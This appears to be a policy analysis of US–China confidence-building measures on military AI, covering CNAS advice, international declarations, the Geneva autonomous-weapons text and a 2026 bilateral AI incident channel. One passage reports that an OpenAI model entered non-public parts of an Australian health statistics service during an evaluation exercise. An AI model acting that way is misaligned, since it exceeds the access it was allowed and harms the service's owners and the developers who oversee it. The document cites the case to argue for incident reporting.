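- They should pursue a comprehensive set of risk-reduction and crisis-management mechanisms with both China and Russia, while recognising the obstacles.

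The rest is work for Washington and its allies. The most important addition is a call for policy and technical criteria specifying exactly how and when to keep humans involved in all nuclear-related processes. These include the launch decision and earlier steps, such as detecting an attack. The United States would write the criteria for itself, but they would also give its negotiators something specific to propose.

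The report also recommends AI-enabled cyber and space defences, partly to reduce what it calls entanglement. If the same satellite serves conventional and nuclear forces, an attack on it meant to win a conventional battle could look like preparation for a nuclear one. Better defences make such an attack less tempting without requiring any agreement. But they might alarm a rival who suspects the same tools could be used to attack.

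The eight recommendations do not include the call to constrain Chinese AI. They also have no separate item on confidence-building measures for conventional AI weapons, the most specific part of the 2023 advice on China. A comprehensive set of mechanisms could include these measures, but Russia's participation would make the set harder to negotiate. In 2025 the United States had strained relations with both China and Russia, which were increasingly coordinating with each other.

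### A wider nuclear pledge

In a November 2025 article for Breaking Defense, Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin returned to conventional weapons, but discussed them mostly in terms of allies and international norms. They wanted Washington to share AI models and testing practices with allies, help them protect their systems from hacking, and build on the State Department's 2023 declaration on military AI. Under their proposal, the declaration's supporters would exchange information about how to make sure AI-enabled weapons perform as designed.

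They asked two things of China itself. Trump and Xi could try to bring other nuclear powers into the 2024 understanding on human control, and could tell their governments to work out how to implement and verify it. France and Britain had already made similar statements. The remaining nuclear powers are Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, including the two countries Horowitz thinks might be most tempted by automation. Widening the pledge could therefore add more safety than having Washington and Beijing repeat it. But China and the United States have limited influence over some of these governments, and a vague pledge by all the nuclear powers may be less useful than a detailed bilateral one.

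The explicit request for verification was new, but the article gives no method. Inspectors would find this promise as hard to check as any other about software inside a secret command system. Implementation is a more promising place to start. Officials could compare what each country means by a human decision, and these discussions might show whether verification is possible at all.

The article did not recommend hotlines or bilateral talks on conventional AI weapons. It also presented norms partly as a tool Washington could use "to pressure Beijing." That framing may have been a practical way to appeal to an administration focused on competition, but it could make Chinese officials less willing to adopt standards that their rival describes as leverage.

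### The advice before the Beijing summit

In May 2026, shortly before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Stokes and Remler published the most detailed agenda in the series. They asked Trump to do the following:

- reaffirm that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons;
- move discussion of AI in nuclear operations down to working-level experts, who would settle what the pledge means in practice;
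- extend the talks to conventional weapons that use AI;
- explore where AI requires changes to the rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may use force;
- work over time towards shared norms and standards, using the recently revived military talks to develop the details.

For the rules of engagement, their examples are an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target and two countries' autonomous ships colliding. The working-level talks could take up questions that presidents are unlikely to settle themselves, such as whether a program may rank the options a leader sees or declare an attack real when only one sensor has detected it.

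Unlike the article of six months earlier, this version left out the other nuclear powers and did not explicitly ask for verification. It brought back bilateral talks on conventional AI weapons, which the 2023 report had covered under military AI in general, and gave the two militaries a definite role. That role addresses the CSIS article's complaint that the Pentagon must talk directly to the Chinese military because the foreign ministry's public statements are a poor guide to what that military does. China had told the UN that it supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them, while Chinese companies advertised such weapons for export.

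Stokes and Remler call military AI the most tractable of the many AI issues between the United States and China because neither government wants an unintended war. Talks on the misuse of AI, by contrast, run into distrust over COVID-19 and China's use of AI against dissidents, and in commercial AI the two countries are competing for markets. Still, a shared interest in avoiding war does not guarantee agreement on every measure that might help. The Chinese military had refused to talk, and rules for conventional weapons quickly raise the question of what American forces are doing near China's coast.

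They also reply to critics who fear that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China. They concede that China has a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments, citing a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. But they argue that because the United States has an established policy on military AI, its diplomats can speak with authority and promote responsible behaviour without limiting American capabilities. This explains why Washington can negotiate confidently but not why Beijing would comply. A better answer is that most of their measures would do the United States little harm if China cheated. The United States can stop working-level talks, and its forces can see the conduct that rules for drone collisions would cover.

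Stokes and Remler argue that if China walks out or uses the talks for show, the United States will at least look responsible to the rest of the world. This argument gives a sceptical president a reason to try negotiating. It would be less helpful if American negotiators came to value looking responsible more than reaching an agreement, because their Chinese counterparts would notice.

The article raises questions about drone encounters but offers no draft rules, although other authors had already proposed some. Horowitz was again recommending an autonomous incidents agreement, and Shugart's proposals for extending the existing sea and air rules were two years old. The analyst Paul Triolo wanted a firmer arrangement, a crisis mechanism in which the governments would define red lines for autonomous military escalation, AI-enabled cyber operations and other uses. Brookings considers even that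 mechanism too much to expect from the next phase of talks. By Brookings' standard, the exchange of views that Stokes and Remler put first is realistic, but it would postpone the hardest drafting.

### Diplomacy and the race for AGI

CNAS also continued to publish advice on competing with China. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), published a month after Remler's article with Stokes, makes six recommendations for assessing and countering Chinese AI, none of which is a military measure to agree with Beijing. Remler also argues that Chinese officials use the term "AI safety" to include protecting the party's political control. If so, negotiators would do better to discuss particular events, such as a collision at sea, than to look for a shared definition of safety.

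In August Stokes extended the combination of rivalry and talks to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that strategic rivalry and the need for coordination will remain in constant tension, and that policymakers should manage that tension instead of choosing one side. By then the two presidents had discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks. Stokes wanted such channels, with allies as well as with China, to cover AGI. AGI is a much broader subject than the drone encounters and nuclear procedures in the May article, and the report's nine main recommendations include no specific military confidence-building measure.

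Two other recommendations make the tension greater than it was in 2023. Stokes wants the United States to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A government may have good reason to plan for such cases, but both recommendations appear in the same public list as the call for diplomatic channels. A Chinese negotiator who has read the list will want to know how the Americans intend to use what they learn in the talks.

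## Government declarations on military AI since 2021

While CNAS authors were writing their advice, governments and their advisers produced several official documents on military AI. Most deal with testing, training, the laws of war and human control. None contains a rule on how autonomous craft from different countries should behave when they meet.

### The National Security Commission on AI, 2021

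Congress set up the commission in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice-chair. It published its final report in March 2021, seven weeks after Horowitz and Scharre's. The report was only advice to Congress and the president. Besides the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, speakers at the CNAS panel that week discussed several of its ideas for reducing strategic risk:

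- The United States should raise AI in its existing strategic talks with Russia and start similar talks with China.
- It should work towards standards for testing AI-enabled weapons.
- It should look for technical ways to verify future agreements.
- Militaries could build in "automated tripwires", limits meant to stop machines from escalating a fight by themselves.

The talks and the testing standards closely match measures in the CNAS report. The tripwires are the closest to a rule for encounters, because they would restrict what a machine may do once an incident has begun. The commission mentioned tripwires in connection with nuclear weapons, but Kerstin Vignard told the panel that some maritime systems would also be good candidates in the short term.

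The commission did not support a ban on autonomous weapons, and in another chapter of its report it urged the Pentagon to prepare for AI as fast as possible. Helen Toner said that people she had spoken to that week, including some from Europe and from campaign groups, read the report as strongly in favour of autonomous weapons. Officials in Beijing may have read it the same way, which would have made an offer of talks look less sincere.

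The United States acted on the nuclear recommendation in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy. As Horowitz notes, the government promised in the review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China agreed to a narrower promise in 2024, which Russia has not joined.

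### The Political Declaration, 2023

In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The Pentagon and the State Department had distilled it from the Pentagon's own policies, according to Breaking Defense. It is not legally binding. The final version, from November 2023, has ten measures. Among other things, endorsing states should:

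- review the legality of their AI weapons and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses;
- train the people who use AI to understand its limits, so that they don't trust it too much;
- give each system a well-defined use and test it for that use throughout its life;
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

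Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* that forty-seven states had endorsed the Declaration by mid-November 2023, and Horowitz put the number at sixty in 2026. The list published by the U.S. State Department (2023) includes close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, but also Libya and Malawi. China and Russia did not endorse the Declaration.

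The United States then tried to turn the principles into policy. At a meeting near Washington in March 2024, the endorsing states planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). According to Just Security, the effort stopped when the administration changed in 2025.

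The Declaration resembles the written code of conduct more than any other CNAS idea. Horowitz and Scharre predicted in 2021 that states would prefer an informal code that limited no capability, and the Declaration fits that description well. It also has the weakness they expected, which is that a state can endorse it without giving up any weapons or telling a rival anything about how it tests them.

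### The Biden–Xi statement, November 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their affirmation closely resembles the pledge on nuclear launches that Horowitz and Scharre had proposed, except that it involves two nuclear powers instead of all of them. It is the only measure discussed here on which Washington and Beijing made a commitment to each other.

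The statement covers less than the 2022 American review, because it leaves out the actions that inform a president's decision, such as early warning.

Neither government has renounced the statement, but American support for wider versions has weakened. On 6 November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems, which called on nuclear powers to make sure that humans keep ultimate control. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted against it. The United States also opposed a more general resolution on military AI, though it had voted for a similar one a year before. That resolution passed by 166 to 5. American diplomats said it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

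Washington's stated objection to the general resolution was about who would govern AI, and the same objection may explain the nuclear vote. That vote doesn't show that Washington now wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. But it makes the proposal by Stokes, Scharre and Wallin to bring other nuclear powers into the 2024 understanding harder to carry out, at least through the UN. A joint statement by a few governments might avoid the objection.

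### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands hosted the first of this series of summits in The Hague in 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, with Singapore among its partners. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026, after postponing it from September 2025, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. Each summit produced a non-binding document that governments could endorse.

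About sixty countries endorsed the first two documents. The United States supported both, but China endorsed only the 2023 document. The Seoul document included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi accepted the shorter statement with Biden. China may have objected to the Seoul wording because, like American policy, it also covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision, but it may equally have objected to something else in the document.

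Support fell sharply in 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries in A Coruña signed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*. Its 20 points included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training (Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026)). These are much like the measures in the Declaration that the United States had promoted three years earlier, so American policy had changed more than the content had.

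Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that tension between the United States and Europe made some other countries hesitant to sign. The American government had also changed its tone. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calling for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality."

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, noted that both great powers had also sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. They want middle powers to continue anyway, and to take over some of the training and other practical help that states had begun under the Political Declaration. This could improve safety in many armed forces, but it would do much less for encounters between American and Chinese drones, because the two governments that matter there are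 absent.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and their expert group adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026. This means that none of the treaty's 128 parties blocked the text, not that 128 governments signed it, although news reports described it as an agreement among 128 countries. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the text is non-binding but diplomats saw it as the most substantial progress in more than ten years of talks.

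The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the text's contents a few days later at a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The text first describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes it as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The text then confirms that the laws of war apply, calls for human judgment and control to ensure that forces obey them, and sets out ways to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life. It also covers responsibility when something goes wrong.

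Governments weakened the text to reach consensus. In August the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, had urged them to keep the definition and the prohibitions intact. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment in practice. France said the text still lacked several subjects, including legal reviews of modified weapons and the technical features of testing. The 2021 CNAS report was most specific about testing, so this omission removes much of the overlap between the text and the report.

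The United States praised the text and wanted more expert work on it. It suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and called this a "confidence building and transparency measure." This proposal is the closest in the Geneva discussion to the CNAS list, but the agreed text does not include it. Russia welcomed the report but saw no need for new restrictions, and said each state should decide how humans control its weapons. In a short statement, China supported further rules within the convention and a next step that everyone could accept, a position broad enough to let it agree to almost any outcome.

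In November, the treaty's members met to decide what to do with the text. A clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened during the last night. By two in the morning on 21 November, the draft no longer promised a treaty, only that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The members finally decided to "elaborate" an instrument, whose legal status remains unsettled. The deadline is two years, according to the newspaper report *128國達成共識 兩年內草擬AI武器監管協議* (星島日報, 2026).

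Any one party can still block a binding result, and Løvold concludes that states that want one will have to seek it elsewhere. Vignard had already told the CNAS panel in 2021 that slow progress might push like-minded states to negotiate a ban outside the UN. She asked what measures would then apply to the leading AI powers that stayed out. Confidence-building measures are one possible answer, since they don't require those powers to accept a ban.

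### How much came from CNAS

The declarations resemble the CNAS proposals, but this is weak evidence that CNAS influenced them, because many people were proposing the same things. The endnotes to Horowitz's 2026 article list studies of AI and nuclear risk by the RAND Corporation in 2018 and SIPRI in 2020, both published before the CNAS report. Jack Shanahan, a general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, had already spoken against using AI in nuclear command. The later lists from UNIDIR and the OpenAI workshop also overlap with the CNAS list.

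CNAS also has personal links to several of these measures. Work, the commission's vice-chair, was chief executive of CNAS before becoming deputy defense secretary in 2014. Kurt Campbell, who co-founded CNAS, was deputy secretary of state when Biden and Xi made their statement. Scharre had earlier worked on Pentagon policy. These links show that CNAS researchers could get officials to listen, but people who move between a think tank and the government carry ideas in both directions.

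Horowitz is the most important case. According to his biography, his Pentagon post from 2022 to 2024 covered force development and emerging capabilities, and he also directed the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. He therefore held a relevant job when the United States launched the Political Declaration, revised it and recruited supporters. But the biography does not credit him with any part in the Declaration, and Breaking Defense does not name him in its account of how officials wrote it. He probably contributed, though this is an inference from his position.

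Even if he did, the ideas may not have come from the CNAS report. The Declaration drew on Pentagon policies, and the Pentagon's AI principles were a year older than the report, which cites them as an example. The Pentagon may have influenced CNAS on responsible use and testing more than the reverse.

The best evidence of direct influence concerns the 2021 commission. Horowitz and Scharre were both consultants to the commission, which heard the CNAS proposals and recommended similar ones. At the March panel, Scharre said he couldn't take any credit for the commission's work. Horowitz was pleased that it had "picked up some of those ideas based on their own research," but said that its members "wrote whatever they wanted" after asking for advice.

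Much less evidence connects CNAS with the other measures. The commission's nuclear recommendation may have contributed to the Biden–Xi statement, which would give CNAS an indirect role, but American officials already held that view of nuclear control. The Netherlands and South Korea led the summits. The Geneva talks began seven years before the CNAS report, and diplomats have used the term "confidence-building measures", which appears in the American remark, since the 1970s.

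### Whether principles help when forces meet

The main criticism of these documents is that their broad principles give little help when opposing forces meet. Suppose an American drone boat and a Chinese one collide in the South China Sea. If the United States has followed the Political Declaration, it has tested its boat, trained the operators and kept a way to switch the boat off, all of which make an accident less likely. But the Declaration doesn't name an officer for either side to call after a collision, or set a standard for judging which boat came too close. It also doesn't require either navy to give notice that its boats will be in the area.

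The other documents have the same gap. The Biden–Xi statement covers only nuclear weapons. The summit documents set out general principles, and neither China nor the United States joined the latest one. The Geneva text covers compliance with the laws of war, but a collision between the forces of two countries at peace falls mostly under the law of the sea. In his 2026 article, Horowitz describes the Political Declaration as an existing confidence-building measure and an autonomous incidents agreement as something governments might still negotiate.

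Supporters reply that shared principles have to come first. Scharre makes a version of this argument when he describes the nuclear pledge as a minimum test. Vignard called the Pentagon's published policies "building blocks" for later cooperation, such as common testing standards. The State Department likewise presented the Declaration as a foundation for exchanges between experts. The 1972 naval agreement lends this view some support, since it relied on collision regulations that both navies already accepted.

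But those regulations were detailed rules for ships, and they applied to both of the navies that kept meeting. The Declaration's principles are much vaguer, and China has not endorsed them. The Declaration's supporters also had little time to build on it, because the work stopped about a year after they planned the working groups. That history can't show whether principles shared among allies would eventually have led to rules with a rival.

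The reply is strongest for measures that depend on common terms. Two militaries can't usefully compare how they test autonomous weapons if they disagree about what such a weapon is or what human control requires. The reply is much weaker for measures that deal with encounters. The Geneva talks took twelve years to agree on a description of an autonomous weapon, but a rule that every uncrewed boat must show a certain light and answer on a certain radio frequency doesn't need that description, and neither does a list of duty officers to call after a collision.

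## The US–China AI talks and the 2026 incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving AI. Horowitz and Scharre's proposed incidents agreement would also have rivals talk after an accident, but it concerns drones and other autonomous craft. American officials have described the new channel mainly as a way to warn about advanced AI models, and neither government has explained in any detail how it will work.

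### The Geneva talks of 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold official talks on AI. Delegations held the first talks in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

One reason may be that the two governments wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as specialised work on AI safety and national security. China seemed to see them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier climate talks. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials objected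 to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

There was no second round. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue. The 2024 American election and the change of president probably contributed. China suspended climate talks and the maritime consultations in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which suggests a longer-lasting problem. If Beijing treats AI talks as a sign of good relations, it may break them off when relations are bad.

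The lapse did not prevent the November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, so presidents can evidently agree on a short principle without regular talks between their officials. An alert system, however, needs officials on both sides who know what to do when an alert arrives.

### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

Trump and Xi revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), announced that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists'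 views, calls the promise of the summit's new channels uncertain.

In July several former American officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to reveal little.

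On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one vague sentence on AI and does not mention an alert system.

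The two presidents then took different positions in public. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that on 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said this was China's position too. Hours later, standing next to Trump at the White House, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI development is "always under human control." China's commerce ministry said the same day that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI. It presumably meant the first in a new series, since the Geneva talks were two years earlier.

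Each government published its own list of what the summit had achieved. The American list is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose passage on AI Lonergan quotes. The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). On AI they match almost word for word:

| | American text | Chinese text |
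|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

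"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two presidents had agreed to use it, but China's English text kept the older term. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, so officials who took the American name literally could exclude the fairly simple software that steers a drone boat from the incident channel.

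China also published an account of the presidents' conversation. Lonergan notes that it includes a call to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and a statement that AI must stay under human control. Neither point is on China's list of eight outcomes, so both are better read as Xi's position than as something Trump accepted.

The governments had agreed to create a channel but had not settled how it would work. A week after the summit, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described an emergency alert system as something Washington would propose.

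### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, and that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of them. The governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). In 2024, Stokes had suggested exchanging information about tests, but for military systems. China's public summary did not list these subjects, so they may have been only what Washington hoped to discuss.

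Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives his full remarks. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account repeated that AI should always be under human control.

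Bessent described two different promises. One covers any military decision. Taken literally, it would rule out a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile, which both navies would be very reluctant to give up. The other, narrower promise is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." A government could keep that promise by having a general approve an attack and then letting thousands of drones choose their own targets. The presidents are much more likely to have meant the narrower promise, since it would require little or no change from either military.

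The agreement would also do little about the accidents that most worry CNAS authors. A drone boat firing on a patrol boat by mistake would not count as a major military operation, though it could lead to one. The word "involved" also has no agreed meaning, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The 2024 nuclear statement covered much less, but it was at least in writing, so officials could cite it afterwards and propose ways to carry it out.

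The US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that Monday. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement on military decisions. This is a little more evidence that Beijing will accept modest pledges on military AI while the chip controls are in force, although an unwritten pledge is very easy to accept.

The AI dialogue was due in November, but by early December neither government appears to have announced that it had taken place. The two militaries did hold their maritime talks and a meeting of their working group on crisis communication in November.

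### The channel compared with an incidents agreement

Under the agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed, an incident would usually be an encounter between craft that both sides could observe. Bessent, by contrast, has referred to a "serious incident" involving either country's AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify which incidents would qualify.

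The same article describes an event that shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If a model had done this to a Chinese government network, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American cyberattack. A quick warning could have corrected that impression, and cases like this are the best argument for the channel. But Washington could have given the warning only if the company had noticed and reported the intrusion.

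In the 1970s each navy had usually seen the collision it was complaining about, but a government whose company loses control of a model may be the only one that knows. To use the channel, it would have to tell a rival something embarrassing. It has a good reason to do so when the rival is likely to discover the incident anyway and suspect the worst. The channel would therefore probably be used mostly for incidents that had crossed a border or were about to. It would still be valuable, because an accident that stays inside one company's computers is unlikely to start a war.

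The two governments may also disagree about what is dangerous. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a risk to the security of its government and ruling party as well as to international security. Beijing might regard an American chatbot that spreads criticism of the party as a serious incident, but Washington almost certainly would not. A short list of examples would be easier to agree on than a general definition, and could start with models that break into government networks.

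Nobody has said publicly which officials would contact each other through the channel. The 1972 agreement sent reports through naval attachés, so each navy knew where to send a complaint. Bessent and He, who led the talks in New York, are both economic officials, whereas security officials and diplomats led the American side in Geneva. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which the people who know most about testing AI models often have no power to act, while the officials who can act lack that knowledge. It names nine American offices or groups of offices that could contribute, including the Treasury, the State Department and the National Security Agency. If a warning about a runaway model reached the Treasury at night, the duty officer might need one agency to judge whether it was true and another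 to respond.

It is also unclear whether the armed forces would take part. China's list of outcomes has a separate line on the two militaries, which agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible." ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two presidents' personal diplomacy. A drone collision would seem to fall under the military memorandum rather than the AI channel, but it is not known whether the memorandum will mention uncrewed craft.

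Having two channels makes sense when the type of incident is obvious but could cause delay when it isn't. If an American military AI agent got into a Chinese command network, the incident could fall under either channel, and each office might assume the other was handling it. The governments could avoid this by requiring the office that first receives a warning to pass it to the other immediately.

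Public descriptions of the channel do not mention rules of behaviour, which is its biggest difference from an incidents agreement. Such a rule for AI might bar each country's agents from entering the other's nuclear command networks. Governments might accept this in principle, but tracing an intrusion to its source is much harder than photographing a ship that breaks a rule at sea.

The AI dialogue could in time provide the regular review that helped the US and Soviet navies, but the September lists mention only one further exchange and no yearly schedule. Lonergan notes that there is also no verification. Radar and cameras show how a drone behaves, but outsiders cannot readily check a government's claim that a model acted against its developer's wishes. A state could therefore use the channel to pass off a deliberate cyberattack as an accident.

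A warning is more credible if it helps the recipient stop the damage. The sender could say which network addresses the model was using and how it got in, so that the other side could block it and check the details against its own records. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in the EconoTimes article that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder this. Details of an intrusion only partly fit that description, because they may show the recipient what the model can do.

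### Proposals for a standing dialogue

Outside experts have tried to fill some of these gaps. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a permanent forum modelled on the US–China military maritime talks. It would have four tasks:

- develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
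- routinely exchange information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules for AI;
- establish procedures for notifying the other side of an incident;
- consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from the AI industry. The governments would introduce the parts in phases. Existing military channels, including the maritime talks and the defence telephone link, would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as drones at sea.

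This design resolves most of the open questions about the September channel. It gives the militaries a clear role, and the review after an incident resembles the annual meetings under the 1972 agreement. Including companies is sensible because they will often be the first to know that a model has misbehaved, but they are competitors and might be unwilling to discuss their failures in front of each other. The four tasks do not include writing rules of behaviour or checking compliance.

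Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. The maritime talks are mixed evidence for this, since disputes over Taiwan have interrupted but never ended them. A similar forum on AI would probably survive in the long run, but it is less clear that it would be working on the day of a crisis.

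Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, in which experts from the two countries meet without their governments. It continued through the two years when official talks on AI had lapsed. The Chinese centre warns that either country could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and it wants channels on AI safety to stay open even when competition is intense. It also lists biological weapons as a shared concern, because AI could help small groups do harm that once required a state laboratory.

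Xiao, the centre's deputy director, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, which is close to what Stokes and his co-authors advised from the American side. Chinese experts have also suggested joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. These would address a weakness of the 2023 CNAS exercise, in which Americans had to guess how Chinese commanders would behave. Officials could also learn where a warning would get stuck in their own bureaucracy, without revealing anything about their weapons.

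Agreement between these experts is encouraging but doesn't show that their governments agree. People who attend such talks for years tend to adopt one another's ideas, and those most hostile to cooperation are less likely to attend. Unofficial talks may help the incident channel most by defining terms, which is slow work that few senior officials have time for.

Lonergan examines the September plans in light of Cold War confidence-building, in which dialogue is meant to make rivals less opaque to each other. According to Lonergan, China's own documents offer grounds for a shared interest. In a 2021 position paper, China said that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. But each government expects AI to bring large military advantages, from better intelligence to more accurate targeting. Each therefore has reason to want more openness from the other while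 keeping its own systems secret.

### A line that nobody answers

One side might not answer when the other uses the channel. China refused the American defence secretary's call during the balloon crisis of 2023, when a telephone link already existed. The two countries also have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond, according to EconoTimes's summary of an article by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Even a prompt alert could therefore fail to stop one side from mistaking a technical fault for an attack.

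*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a comment for the Institute for Security and Technology, says that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. It appeared on 25 September, a few hours before the White House published its list, and reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Godek and Elmgren also want the governments to build their channels before a crisis. LaRoche's criticism supports this, because officials can't work out what counts as an incident in the few hours when they need to know.

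Practice would help with some of the difficulties. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, so each side knew that the equipment worked and that somebody was on duty. Regular messages about minor AI incidents could give the same assurance and would show officials what a normal alert looks like. They would not help if Chinese leaders ordered officials to ignore the line, as they may have done in 2023.

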